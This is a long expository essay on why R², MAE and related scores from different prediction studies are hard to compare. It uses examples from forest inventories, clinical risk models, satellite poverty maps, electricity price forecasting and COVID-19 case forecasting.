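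For maple, the model's MAE fell from 0.051 in cross-validation to 0.025 in the reserves, and its RMSE fell from 0.124 to 0.062, but its R² also fell, from 0.258 to 0.021. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower R² to maple's share varying much less in the reserves. The RMSE and R² values imply that the standard deviation of maple's share was roughly 0.14 at the inventory sites and 0.06 in the reserves. The model's typical error halved, but the error from predicting maple's average share everywhere fell by even more, so the model was hardly better than that simple prediction in the reserves.

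Maple was not an isolated case.

| Class | MAE, cross-validation | MAE, reserves | R², cross-validation | R², reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.258 | 0.021 |
| Fir | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| Arolla pine | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.339 | 0.610 |
| Oak | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.236 | 0.649 |
| Ash | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.242 | 0.647 |
| Pine | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.599 | 0.421 |

Arolla pine showed the opposite pattern to maple, as its MAE tripled while its R² nearly doubled. Six of the ten classes with an R² in both tests had one score improve and the other get worse. Of these six, fir, larch and the mixed class of other species had small changes in R², while maple, Arolla pine and oak had larger ones.

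When an outcome hardly varies, R² can be very poor even if the model's errors are small. In a separate test on 132 whole reserve plots, only one plot contained any chestnut, and its share there was 0.4%. The model's MAE for chestnut was only 0.001, but its R² was about −46.5. Including that value would have lowered the average R² across species from 0.733 to −3.560, so Zhou and colleagues left chestnut out of the average. Someone comparing average R² values from two such studies would need to know which species each had left out.

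### Case mix in medical risk models

Many medical models predict whether something will happen, such as a heart attack, so researchers can't score them with the usual R² and MAE. The most common score is the c-statistic, also called the AUC. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The c-statistic measures discrimination, which is how well the model separates the two groups.

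Discrimination is easier when patients differ more. A model usually ranks patients better in a mixture of healthy 30-year-olds and ill 75-year-olds than in a group of 70-year-olds who all smoke. Medical researchers call the make-up of the population its case mix. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends calculating the SD of the model's linear predictor as one way to measure how varied the case mix is. The linear predictor is the weighted sum of a patient's characteristics that the model converts into a risk.

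For a rare event, a little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a logistic model gives everyone the correct risk, and its linear predictor follows a bell curve with SD s. Among the people who have the event, the curve has the same SD but is shifted up by s². The c-statistic is then

c = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1.35 the c-statistic is 0.83, and with s = 0.95 it is 0.75. The model is exactly right about every patient's risk in both populations, so the whole gap of 0.08 comes from case mix.

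Studies of heart disease models show a similar pattern, though not consistently. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes work by Pennells and colleagues, who tested one model on data from many studies. The c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for each extra five years in the SD of age. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* reviewed tests of several formulas for ten-year cardiovascular disease risk, including versions of the Framingham score. The c-statistic was highest in studies with a varied case mix among women, but showed no such trend among men. It rose with the SD of age and of total cholesterol, but fell with the SD of HDL cholesterol. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so some inconsistency isn't surprising.

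A low c-statistic in a new population can also mean that the model's weights are wrong there. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmarks to distinguish this from the effect of a different case mix. One is the c-statistic that the model would have in the new population if all its predicted risks were correct. If this benchmark is lower than the original c-statistic, the case mix has made discrimination harder. If the observed c-statistic is lower than the benchmark, the weights are probably wrong. Another benchmark is the c-statistic after refitting the model's weights in the new population.

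*Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* reports that in a group made up only of older adults, the original Framingham score had a c-statistic of 0.577 for women and 0.583 for men. A new formula developed for this group estimated risk more accurately but didn't discriminate noticeably better, so wrong weights can't be the main reason for the low c-statistics. The narrow age range may be part of the reason, but the usual risk factors may also be less informative in old age.

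### Does discrimination or calibration survive a change in case mix?

Researchers also check whether a risk model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the event. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that whether discrimination or calibration stays the same when the case mix changes depends on the direction of cause and effect.

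Calibration depends on how likely the outcome is for people with given characteristics, while discrimination depends on how those characteristics are distributed among people with the outcome and among people without it. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how common each value of the cause is, with the cause's effect unchanged.

Prognostic models usually predict an outcome from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. A hospital may see more high-risk patients than a family doctor does, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both places. A model that is well calibrated in one place is therefore well calibrated in the other, but its c-statistic changes.

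In diagnosis, the outcome usually causes the inputs, as a heart attack causes chest pain. Heart attacks are more common at the hospital, but patients with heart attacks have the same symptoms in both places, and patients without them also have the same symptoms in both places. The c-statistic therefore stays the same, but calibration fails because chest pain is more likely to mean a heart attack at the hospital.

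The argument follows from the definition, and van Amsterdam's simulation of screening, family-practice and hospital populations gives the expected results. The test on real models is much weaker. It measured how much each model's c-statistic changed from its original value in 1,170 validations of published cardiovascular models. The variance of these changes was about 88% lower for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones, as expected. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data had no usable measure of calibration, so half of the argument went untested.

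Real populations can also differ in more than case mix. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 new patients. The model greatly overestimated their risk, and their actual odds of inflammation were roughly a third of what it predicted. Because this is a prognostic task, calibration should have held if only case mix had differed. Patients with the same recorded characteristics evidently had different risks in the two groups, which van Amsterdam's definition of case mix rules out. The c-statistic was 0.708 in the original patients and 0.718 in the new ones, but the new sample was too small to show that discrimination had stayed the same (95% interval 0.576 to 0.831).

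The same distinction helps to explain why the house-price and brain-age examples differ. Floor area affects price, so a change in the mix of houses changed R² but not the typical error. In the brain-age example, the outcome, age, affects the measurements used to predict it, so a change in the mix of ages changed the errors as well. R² depends on the spread of the outcome in both cases, so knowing the causal direction doesn't make R² safe to compare across studies.

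### Is R² comparable across datasets?

Some methodologists nevertheless recommend R² for this purpose. Chicco et al. do so partly because it has no units. Li goes further and describes "variance explained" (R² as a percentage) as independent of the data's units, mean and variance. On this view, it can be used to compare models across any numerical data and any discipline.

R² does not depend on the units of the outcome. It also stays the same if one city's houses cost twice as much as another's and all the errors are twice as large, whereas MAE doubles. Errors in predicting prices and incomes often grow with the amounts involved, and in those cases R² is a fairer comparison than MAE.

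The claim about variance is wrong, however, and Li's own equations show why. One of them relates RMSE to R² and the SD of the observed outcomes, s:

RMSE = s × √[(1 − R²)(n − 1)/n]

If RMSE stays at 30 while the outcome's standard deviation, s, falls from 100 to 40, R² falls from 0.91 to 0.44 in a large sample. A model can therefore have a different R² in a more uniform population, even though Li classes R² as independent of variance. Li does so because s drops out of the equation linking R² to the standardised error, RMSE/s, but it drops out only because the standardised error already includes it.

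Li's simulations don't test the claim either, because they varied the sample size and the amount of noise in the predictions but not the spread of the true outcomes.

A relative score that uses absolute errors instead of squared ones also depends on the spread of the outcome. Li also recommends a score equal to one minus the model's total absolute error divided by the total absolute error from always predicting the mean. If prices and errors in the two cities are bell-shaped, this score would be about 0.70 and 0.25. De Lange and colleagues likewise found that relative versions of the absolute and squared error changed with the age range.

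So R² can be compared across units, but not across populations with different spreads unless the errors happen to grow in proportion.

The two studies with R² values of 0.85 and 0.70 leave 15% and 30% of the variance unexplained. If both measured the outcome in the same units, their RMSEs are equal when the outcome's SD in the first study is √2, or about 1.41, times its SD in the second. If the ratio is larger, the study with the lower R² has the smaller RMSE. Standardising both scores to a common population is a more formal way to adjust for the difference in spread, but it needs further assumptions.

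A difference in spread sometimes makes a comparison more convincing. If the study with an R² of 0.85 had the more uniform test set, range restriction would have lowered its R², so its higher score needs another explanation.

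## Why regions and years differ in difficulty

Prediction can be harder in one study than in another even when outcomes vary equally in both. Floor area may affect house prices less in one city than in another, prices may have risen since the researchers built the model, or the test data may come from an unusually turbulent year.

### When the relation itself changes

Suppose again that each extra square metre adds 3 thousand to a house's price, and that the leftover errors have an SD of 30 thousand. If floor areas have an SD of 20 square metres, the variance of prices is 3² × 20² + 30² = 4,500. In a second city, floor areas and leftover errors vary just as much, but an extra square metre adds only 2 thousand.

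| Test | Mean squared error | Variance of prices | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city, model fitted there | 900 | 4,500 | 0.80 |
| Second city, model fitted there | 900 | 2,500 | 0.64 |
| Second city, model from the first city | 1,300 | 2,500 | 0.48 |
| The same, with predictions 30 too low on average | 2,200 | 2,500 | 0.12 |

The fall from 0.80 to 0.64 occurs because floor area predicts price less well in the second city. No model that uses only floor area could do better there. The falls to 0.48 and 0.12 come from using the wrong rule, and refitting the model would reverse them. The squared correlation is 0.64 in all three tests in the second city, so a paper that reported only that figure would not show the accuracy lost by moving the model.

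Satellite maps of wealth show a similar pattern. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, tested a model on survey data from 34 African countries. The squared correlation was 0.68 with training data from the target country and still above 0.65 without it. But without that data, the model predicted the overall level of wealth less accurately, so it was better at ranking villages than at estimating how rich they were.

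### Variance between and within regions

When a test set covers several regions, its total variance has two parts:

total variance = variance of the regional means (B) + average variance within regions (W)

If two equally large regions have mean outcomes of 100 and 200 and an SD of 20 within each, the between-region variance B is 50² = 2,500 and the within-region variance W is 20² = 400. A model that predicts the regional mean for everyone has a mean squared error of 400. Its pooled R² is 1 − 400/2,900 = 0.86, but its R² within each region is 0 because it predicts the same value for everyone there.

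If we define the within-region R² as 1 − MSE/W, the two scores are linked by

pooled R² = 1 − (1 − within-region R²) × W / (B + W)

With these regions, increasing the within-region R² from 0 to 0.5 raises the pooled R² only from 0.86 to 0.93. A reader comparing pooled scores could hardly tell a useful local model from a list of regional averages. MAE doesn't have this problem, since the pooled MAE is the average of the regional MAEs, weighted by region size. If outcomes within regions follow a bell curve, the list of averages has an MAE of about 16, whether pooled or calculated within regions.

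A model can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose it predicts the differences within each region exactly but centres its predictions on 150 in both regions. Every prediction is off by 50, so the pooled R² is 0.14 and the within-region R² is −5.25. This model would still be ideal for choosing the poorest villages inside one region, because it ranks them perfectly.

### Country differences in wealth mapping

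*High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Lee and Braithwaite, 2020) shows how much R² varies between countries when the method stays the same. Lee and Braithwaite predicted village wealth in 25 countries from satellite images, night-time lights and online maps, using the same wealth index everywhere. For each country, they tested one model trained on that country's own data and another trained only on the other 24 countries.

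| Country | R², trained on the same country | R², trained on the other 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Guinea | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Togo | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Chad | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Kenya | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The gap between Chad and South Africa in the first column is larger than the gap between the two published studies in the example, which scored 0.85 and 0.70. Mozambique and Guinea have the two highest scores in both columns, and South Africa and Kenya have the two lowest. Since the training data in the two columns don't overlap, the differences in difficulty seem to come from the countries or their surveys. Part of the reason may be that wealth varies more in some countries than in others, but the R² values alone aren't enough to determine this.

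Training locally wasn't always better. In Kenya, Togo, Burkina Faso and Sierra Leone, the model trained on data from other countries scored higher, perhaps because it had many more examples to learn from.

Lee and Braithwaite's scores may be too high. The surveys shift each village's published coordinates to protect privacy, and Lee and Braithwaite used a village's recorded wealth to narrow down where it might really be. That would inflate the scores if they did it for test villages too. But an independent study gives some support to the differences between countries. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, applied a much simpler model to ten countries and got an R² of 0.58 in Kenya and 0.65 in Nigeria, compared with Lee and Braithwaite's single-country scores of 0.74 and 0.89. Accuracy was lower in Kenya than in Nigeria in both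 studies, although the scores differed widely between them.

Lee and Braithwaite also report an R² of 0.917 for a test that ignored national borders. This is higher than either average in the table, as expected if differences between countries added to the variance. If accuracy within countries had stayed at 0.88, about 30% of the variance in wealth would have to lie between countries to produce this result, according to the formula for pooled R². That is plausible, since Zheng and colleagues put the share at roughly 20%, though they used predicted wealth and a different measure of inequality. The pooled model also had more training data, which may have contributed to the rise.

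Zheng and colleagues' R² of 0.63 is probably closer in kind to the country averages of 0.88 and 0.86 than to 0.917. They call it "continent-level performance", which sounds like a pooled score, but according to their methods section, they trained on all the countries and tested on one target country at a time.

### Urban and rural areas

The same decomposition applies inside a country, because towns are usually richer than villages and are easy to recognise from above. In all ten countries, Aiken and colleagues found that their model ranked places less accurately within urban areas, rural areas or both than across the whole country. The rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones.

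They also report the correlation between wealth and being urban. Its square is the share of the variance in wealth that lies between urban and rural areas, so we can calculate how much the model improves on knowing only whether a place is urban. The last column below compares the model's squared error with that of a baseline that predicts average urban wealth for every urban place and average rural wealth for every rural one.

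| Country | National R² | Share of variance between urban and rural | R² against the urban–rural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Honduras and Mexico have the same national R², but the model removes 20% of the baseline's squared error in Honduras and 54% in Mexico. India has the lowest national R² of the six countries but one of the better scores against the baseline. These figures are rough because they combine rounded averages over 100 random splits. The surveys also differ, for example because the Indian data record estimated consumption instead of household assets.

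This matters for anyone using a map only within cities or only within the countryside. Aiken and colleagues simulated aid programmes that used the predictions to target the poorest fifth of places. Nationwide programmes reached 54% to 71% of the right places, while programmes confined to urban areas reached 46% to 65%.

Neither rural nor urban areas are always harder to predict. Accuracy was higher among rural places in seven of the ten countries and among urban places in Colombia, Peru and the United States. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.756 in rural areas of Sri Lanka and 0.516 in urban ones. They suggest that the urban correlation may be lower because urban communities differed less on the index of household assets, which would be another case of range restriction.

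Algama and colleagues also trained the model on eight of the country's nine provinces at a time and checked what share of the poorest quarter of communities it identified in the ninth. It identified 94% in Western Province but only 46% in Northern Province, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random in either province. A study of just one of these provinces could have made the same method look excellent or mediocre.

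The errors also often have a consistent direction. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that models in East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in richer, urban ones. A mostly rural test set will therefore include a systematic error that partly cancels out in a national average. In the same study, methods that let the relation between predictors and welfare vary from place to place improved accuracy overall but barely helped where the models had done worst.

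### Price levels and the energy crisis

Years differ in some of the same ways as regions, most simply in the level of prices. If a model's predictions are always off by 10% and the average price is 100, its MAE is 10. If all prices rise by 30% and the errors are still 10%, its MAE rises to 13, but R² stays the same, as it did when house prices and errors both doubled. This assumes that the model's predictions rise with prices. A model that nobody updated would now predict about 30 too low on average.

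Electricity prices in the 2021–22 energy crisis are a much larger example. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, scored several methods for predicting the next day's hourly prices in Germany and Luxembourg. The table gives the MAE, in euros per megawatt-hour, for their hybrid of a linear model and a neural network, and for two established methods, the neural network DNN and the linear model LEAR.

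| Method | Before the crisis (January–August 2021) | Crisis (September 2021–mid-January 2023) | After the crisis (to mid-January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 6.19 | 24.81 | 12.27 |
| DNN | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| LEAR | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |

El Mahtout and Ziel used the same models in all three periods and refitted them every day, so the coefficients kept adapting. MAE still quadrupled or more during the crisis. A review that listed LEAR's 7.88 from early 2021 beside the hybrid's 12.27 from 2023 would rank LEAR first, although LEAR was less accurate than the hybrid in every period. The models' order can also change between periods. DNN was more accurate than LEAR before and during the crisis but less accurate afterwards.

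Much of the rise in MAE may just reflect higher prices. According to *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons* (2024), German prices averaged about 40 euros until late 2021 and slightly under 100 from 2023. *Multivariate Scenario Generation of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (2023) reports an average of around 200 during the crisis. So prices rose roughly fivefold and the three methods' errors rose 4.0 to 4.5 times, though the periods don't match exactly. Similarly, in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), MAE fell by almost half between 2022 and 2023, but errors were a smaller share of the average price in 2022 than in 2023.

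### Calm and volatile periods

The level of prices and how much they fluctuate can vary independently. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports that the average price in New England clearly rose during the crisis, but the extreme prices weren't much larger than in earlier years. A percentage error adjusts for the level of prices but not for their fluctuations.

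Percentage errors can also make small misses look large when prices are near zero. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026) uses a symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the actual and modelled prices, and describes this as a fair way to compare years with very different price levels. But a prediction of 3 euros for a price of 1 euro has an error of 100%, while a prediction of 220 euros for a price of 200 has an error of only 9.5%. A year with many hours of nearly free electricity could therefore score badly even if its errors in euros were tiny. Germany has many hours with negative prices, for which percentages make even less sense.

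An alternative is to compare the model with a naive forecast for the same days, such as yesterday's price, because that forecast also does badly when prices jump. *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market* (2024), a study of the Irish market, found that prices became harder to forecast over three years. The models' MAE rose, and so did its ratio to the naive forecast's MAE, but the ratio rose by a smaller percentage. The naive forecast must therefore have become less accurate too, and only part of the rise in the models' MAE reflects worse performance relative to that forecast.

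The same ratio can reverse a comparison between countries. For 2023 and 2024, El Mahtout and Ziel report a lowest MAE of 10.79 in Spain and 11.55 in Germany. These are 34.8% and 31.7% of the naive forecast's MAE in each country, so the best German result was better relative to how hard the market was to predict. LEAR, however, had both a lower MAE and a lower ratio in Spain.

Two studies' errors can be compared directly when they use the same market and test period. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices and their Volatility with LSTMs* (2023) compares its MAE of 7.08 with an earlier study's 7.66, both for 2020 and 2021. The gap of 0.58 would not show which model was more accurate if one study had used a test period one year later.

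### COVID-19 waves in Cyprus

Epidemics change in scale even faster than prices. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) forecasts daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus over the next seven days. It tests the forecasts on three periods: one with the second half of the largest wave and all of a later one, one with no waves, and one at the end of the data. The table shows results for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and was trained here on data from all the countries, and for two naive forecasts. One naive forecast repeats the latest daily count, and the other repeats the average of the past week.

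| Test days | XGBoost, MAPE | XGBoost, MAE | Latest count, MAE | Past week's average, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 24.5% | 361 | 445 | 492 |
| – wave days only | 23.5% | 512 | 636 | 657 |
| – other days only | 25.9% | 146 | 173 | 256 |
| Second period | 19.2% | 40 | 69 | 47 |
| Third period | 20.3% | 116 | 210 | 155 |

The MAE was nine times as large in the first period as in the second, but the percentage error was only about a quarter higher. Within the first period, the model's percentage error was slightly lower during the waves than outside them, even though its MAE was 3.5 times as large. The MAEs alone would make waves look much harder to forecast.

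The choice of naive forecast also affects the comparison. XGBoost's MAE was 19%, 42% and 45% lower than that of repeating the latest count in the three periods, so it appeared to do well in the quiet second period. Compared with using the past week's average, the reductions were 27%, 15% and 25%, making the second period its weakest. Repeating the latest count is easy to beat when cases are stable but daily reports are noisy.

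Komodromos and colleagues retrained the model for each period, so the amount and type of training data also changed. Scoring a single trained model in all three periods would isolate the effect of epidemic activity more cleanly.

### How far ahead the forecast looks

A forecast for next week is usually less accurate than one for tomorrow. How much less depends on how the outcome moves. In a random walk, each day's value is the previous day's plus an unpredictable step, so the best forecast for any future day is today's value. After h days the error is the sum of h independent steps. If each step has variance σ², the error has variance hσ² and, for bell-shaped steps,

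MAE = σ × √(2h/π)

Forecasting four days ahead instead of one doubles the MAE, because √4 = 2. If the daily steps have an SD of 5, the MAE rises from 4.0 to 8.0.

Many outcomes instead drift back towards an average, so the error soon levels off as the horizon grows. If half of any deviation from the average disappears each day, the MAE four days ahead is only about 15% larger than one day ahead. Multiplying every published MAE by the square root of the horizon would therefore be wrong. Even a rough adjustment is difficult when a paper averages over several horizons, as Komodromos and colleagues do over seven days. The time of day can also matter. El Mahtout and Ziel's models predict all 24 hours of the next day at once, and their errors are largest in the peak hours rather than the last ones.

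For outcomes that change slowly, such as wealth, the relevant horizon may be a decade. Zheng and colleagues calculated how well an old census predicted the next one, ten years later. The R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, so the old census predicted fairly well in Malawi but did worse than a single national average in Mozambique.

They also tested whether satellite images could predict the change in wealth at each location over the decade. With full census data for training, their model's average R² for wealth in a given year was 0.85 to 0.87 in Malawi and 0.73 to 0.74 in Mozambique. For the change in wealth, it was 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique. Lasting differences between places make up much of the variance in wealth levels, and subtracting one census from the other removes them. As with regional averages, a high score for levels can come largely from differences that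 persist for decades, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would track progress.

### Questions for any pair of studies

- **Did both studies test the same regions?** If not, a third study that applied one method to both places can show which is harder. For Kenya and Nigeria, two such studies exist.
- **Are the scores within regions or across them?** Look for whether the authors pooled the predictions before scoring them, and don't rely on a phrase such as "all countries", which may describe only the training data. If a paper gives the regional means and SDs, the formula for pooled R² converts one kind of score into the other.
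- **Did the tests cover the same period?** If not, compare the average outcome and the error of a naive forecast in each period. An MAE that is twice as high in a year when the naive error also doubled is no evidence of a worse method.
- **Did both studies predict equally far ahead?** Use the scores for a horizon that both papers report, if there is one. Check too whether they predicted the level of the outcome or its change.

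## How measurement error and aggregation change the score

Two studies that predict maize yield may have tested their models against quite different numbers. In *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development*, Burke and colleagues compared average maize yields from household surveys with government figures for the same areas of Ethiopia, Malawi and Nigeria. The highest correlation was 0.39, in Ethiopia. Even a model that reproduced the Ethiopian survey figures perfectly would have a squared correlation of only 0.15 with the government figures.

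### Different outcomes under one name

Official poverty statistics are usually based on consumption, the value of what a household uses up in a given period. Many satellite studies of poverty instead predict an index of household assets, as Algama and colleagues and *Beyond Point Predictions* do. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (2025) predicts the number of people below an income threshold in each district. That number depends on the district's population, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising crowded districts.

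Scores for consumption are typically lower than scores for assets. Burke and colleagues list an R² of 0.54 for consumption in Uganda, which is below all five of their R² values for asset wealth. They say researchers have attributed the difference partly to noisier consumption data. Changing a survey's recall period or list of items can lead it to understate spending by more than 25% compared with household diaries. The lower R² for consumption is therefore weak evidence that the prediction method is worse.

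Forest biomass has a similar problem because researchers estimate it by putting tree trunk measurements into a formula. In *Spatial Structure of Above-Ground Biomass Limits Accuracy of Carbon Mapping in Rainforest*, Guitet, Hérault and colleagues (2015) point out that some studies use only trunk diameter and ignore differences in height and wood density. This makes the forest look more uniform than it is and reduces the RMSE. Their own figures leave out palms and trees under 20 cm across, which hold roughly 10–14% of total biomass.

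How the outcome is defined can change R² even when the experiments are the same. In *A cross-study analysis of drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, Xia, Allen and colleagues (2021) used one screening project's results to predict another's for 17,259 pairs of drugs and cancer cell lines that both projects had tested. R² was 0.30 when they summarised each experiment by the area under the response curve over a fixed range of doses, but 0.02 when they used the area above the curve over whatever doses each project had tested.

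### The noise ceiling

Suppose a study defines its outcome well but measures it with random error:

recorded value = true value + error

Let the true values have variance V, and let the errors average zero, have variance s² and be unrelated to the true values. A perfect model predicts every true value, but it still misses each recorded value by the error. Its mean squared error is s², and the recorded values have variance V + s², so

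highest possible R² = 1 − s² / (V + s²) = V / (V + s²)

Measurement error limits the R² a model can reach, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. If the true values have variance V = 1 and the measurement error has variance s² = 0.25, a model that predicts the true values perfectly scores 1/1.25 = 0.80. If researchers average n independent measurements of each case, the error variance falls to s²/n, so five measurements raise the ceiling to 1/1.05 = 0.95.

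Measurement error lowers an imperfect model's R² by the same proportion as the perfect model's, provided the errors are also unrelated to the imperfect model's predictions. If its R² against the true values is 0.85, its mean squared error is 0.15. Against single measurements, its mean squared error is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, and its R² is 1 − 0.40/1.25 = 0.68, which is 0.85 × 0.80. Measurement error also affects MAE. If the errors are bell-shaped, the perfect model has an MAE of 0.40 against single measurements and 0.18 against averages of five.

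Some of the noise in village surveys comes from interviewing only a few households per village. *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level* (2025) uses a Tanzanian survey with 12,563 households in 608 clusters, or about 21 per cluster. If the standard deviation of income within a village equals the mean, an average over 21 households has a standard error of about 22% of the mean. Burke and colleagues say that economic and agricultural outcomes often vary even more than that within villages.

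The ceiling also depends on how much the true values vary. Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, assumed the same laboratory error for two sets of measurements of how tightly molecules bind to proteins. The highest achievable correlation was 0.95 for the set that spanned 9.75 log units and 0.89 for the one that spanned 6. Readers therefore can't simply apply one study's ceiling to another.

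Consistent errors don't limit the highest possible score in the way random errors do. If farmers with large fields always overstate their harvests, a model can learn to predict the overstatement. Its score then measures how well it predicts reported harvests rather than actual harvests.

### Noisy test data and noisy training data

Random errors in the test outcomes worsen the expected score no matter how good the model is. Such errors in the training outcomes worsen it only if they lead the model to learn a worse rule, and with enough training cases they largely cancel out.

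Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, separated the effect of noise in the training data from the effect of noise in the test data. They took eight datasets of chemical properties, treated the recorded values as true, and added increasing amounts of random noise. They trained four kinds of model on the noisy values, then tested each model against both equally noisy test values and the original ones. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy came from noise in the test values. For each one-unit increase in the standard deviation of the added noise, RMSE rose by 0.36 to 0.98 units on the noisy test values, while on the original values the change ranged from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.27.

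Some of the toxicity models already had R² values near zero, so they had little accuracy to lose. The models also weren't always robust to noise. When Kolmar and Grulke skipped a step that condenses the many chemical descriptors into fewer variables, the RMSE of ridge regression rose only 1.0 to 1.9 times as fast on the noisy test values as on the original ones, because the model was learning the noise.

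Burke and colleagues ran a similar simulation for satellite predictions, using about 4,000 African villages. They trained random forests to predict asset wealth from night-time lights after making the data noisier by moving the villages' coordinates, calculating village wealth from fewer households, or adding random reporting errors. They repeated this 200 times at each level of noise. Accuracy fell steadily on test data with the same kind of noise but stayed almost constant on unaltered test data. The unaltered data already contained the survey's own noise, so even those scores probably understate how well the models predicted true wealth.

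Lobell and colleagues estimated maize yields in Uganda from satellite images, using a model fitted to crop cuts, which are harvests from 8-by-8-metre squares within fields. The squared correlation between the estimates and the crop cuts was 0.25, but it was 0.55 with harvests of whole fields. If the fields were comparable, at most 0.25/0.55, or 45%, of the variance in the crop cuts reflected differences in whole-field yields. However, the whole-field harvests covered fewer fields, so some of the gap may have another cause.

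Farmers' reports of their yields can be even noisier than crop cuts. For sorghum in Mali, the squared correlation with satellite estimates was 0.23 to 0.25 for crop cuts and 0.05 to 0.06 for reported yields, depending on the satellite.

### When averaging over larger units raises R²

Scores tend to be higher for districts than for villages, partly because district averages are less noisy. Averaging also removes real differences between households or villages that the model may have been unable to predict.

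Take households grouped into villages. As before, let B be the variance of the true village means and W the variance within villages. Split the model's squared error in the same way, into a part S from errors shared by a whole village and a part I from errors that vary between its households. For averages over m randomly chosen households,

R² = 1 − (S + I/m) / (B + W/m)

The table shows two models for B = 1 and W = 3.

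| Model | S | I | R², single households | R², averages of 10 | R², whole villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at villages, blind to differences within them | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Good at differences within villages, poor at village levels | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Averaging raises R² if the model explains a larger share of the variance between units than within them, and lowers it if the share is smaller. It therefore raises R² for a satellite model that makes one prediction per village, but could lower it for a model that relies on each household's size and schooling and misses local prices.

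Guitet and colleagues tested one model of forest biomass in French Guiana on units of very different sizes. They trained it on every second plot of 2,507 inventory plots, each about half a hectare, and tested it on the rest. The model combined environmental maps with kriging, which interpolates between nearby plots. Their "R²" is a squared correlation, but they also report the slope of a line relating predicted to measured biomass. The last column shows the highest R² the model could have had, calculated from this slope and the identity linking squared correlation and R².

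| Unit | RMSE (tonnes per hectare) | Squared correlation | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plots | 90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 km cells | 63 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 2 km cells | 47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 4 km cells | 46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Areas of 10–50 km² | 31 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Areas above 100 km² | 18 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Averaging single plots into 2 km cells halved the RMSE and more than doubled the squared correlation, but increasing the cell size to 4 km barely improved either score. Averaging to 2 km had already removed much of the local variation, and neighbouring plots probably shared the errors that remained.

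The published score rises from 0.64 for areas of 10–50 km² to 0.90 for areas above 100 km², but R² doesn't seem to have improved. In the largest areas, predictions rose by only 0.39 tonnes for each extra tonne of measured biomass. The model put the areas in nearly the right order but greatly understated the differences between them. RMSE still fell, because large areas differ less from one another. A simpler model without kriging had an RMSE of 40 at both scales, but its squared correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.59. The two groups of areas also came from different inventories in different parts of the territory, so size may not explain the whole change.

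As far as aggregation is concerned, two papers' scores are comparable only if they were computed for units of similar size. Some papers report scores for more than one size of unit, as Yeh and colleagues evidently did for villages and districts.

### Filtered and truncated outcomes

Researchers often drop extreme or doubtful cases before testing a model, which can raise or lower R². Suppose outcomes and predictions follow bell curves, the outcome has variance 1, and a well-calibrated model has an R² of 0.80. If the researchers remove the highest and lowest tenth of outcomes from the test set, the variance falls to 0.44 and R² to 0.59, even though RMSE improves slightly, from 0.45 to 0.42.

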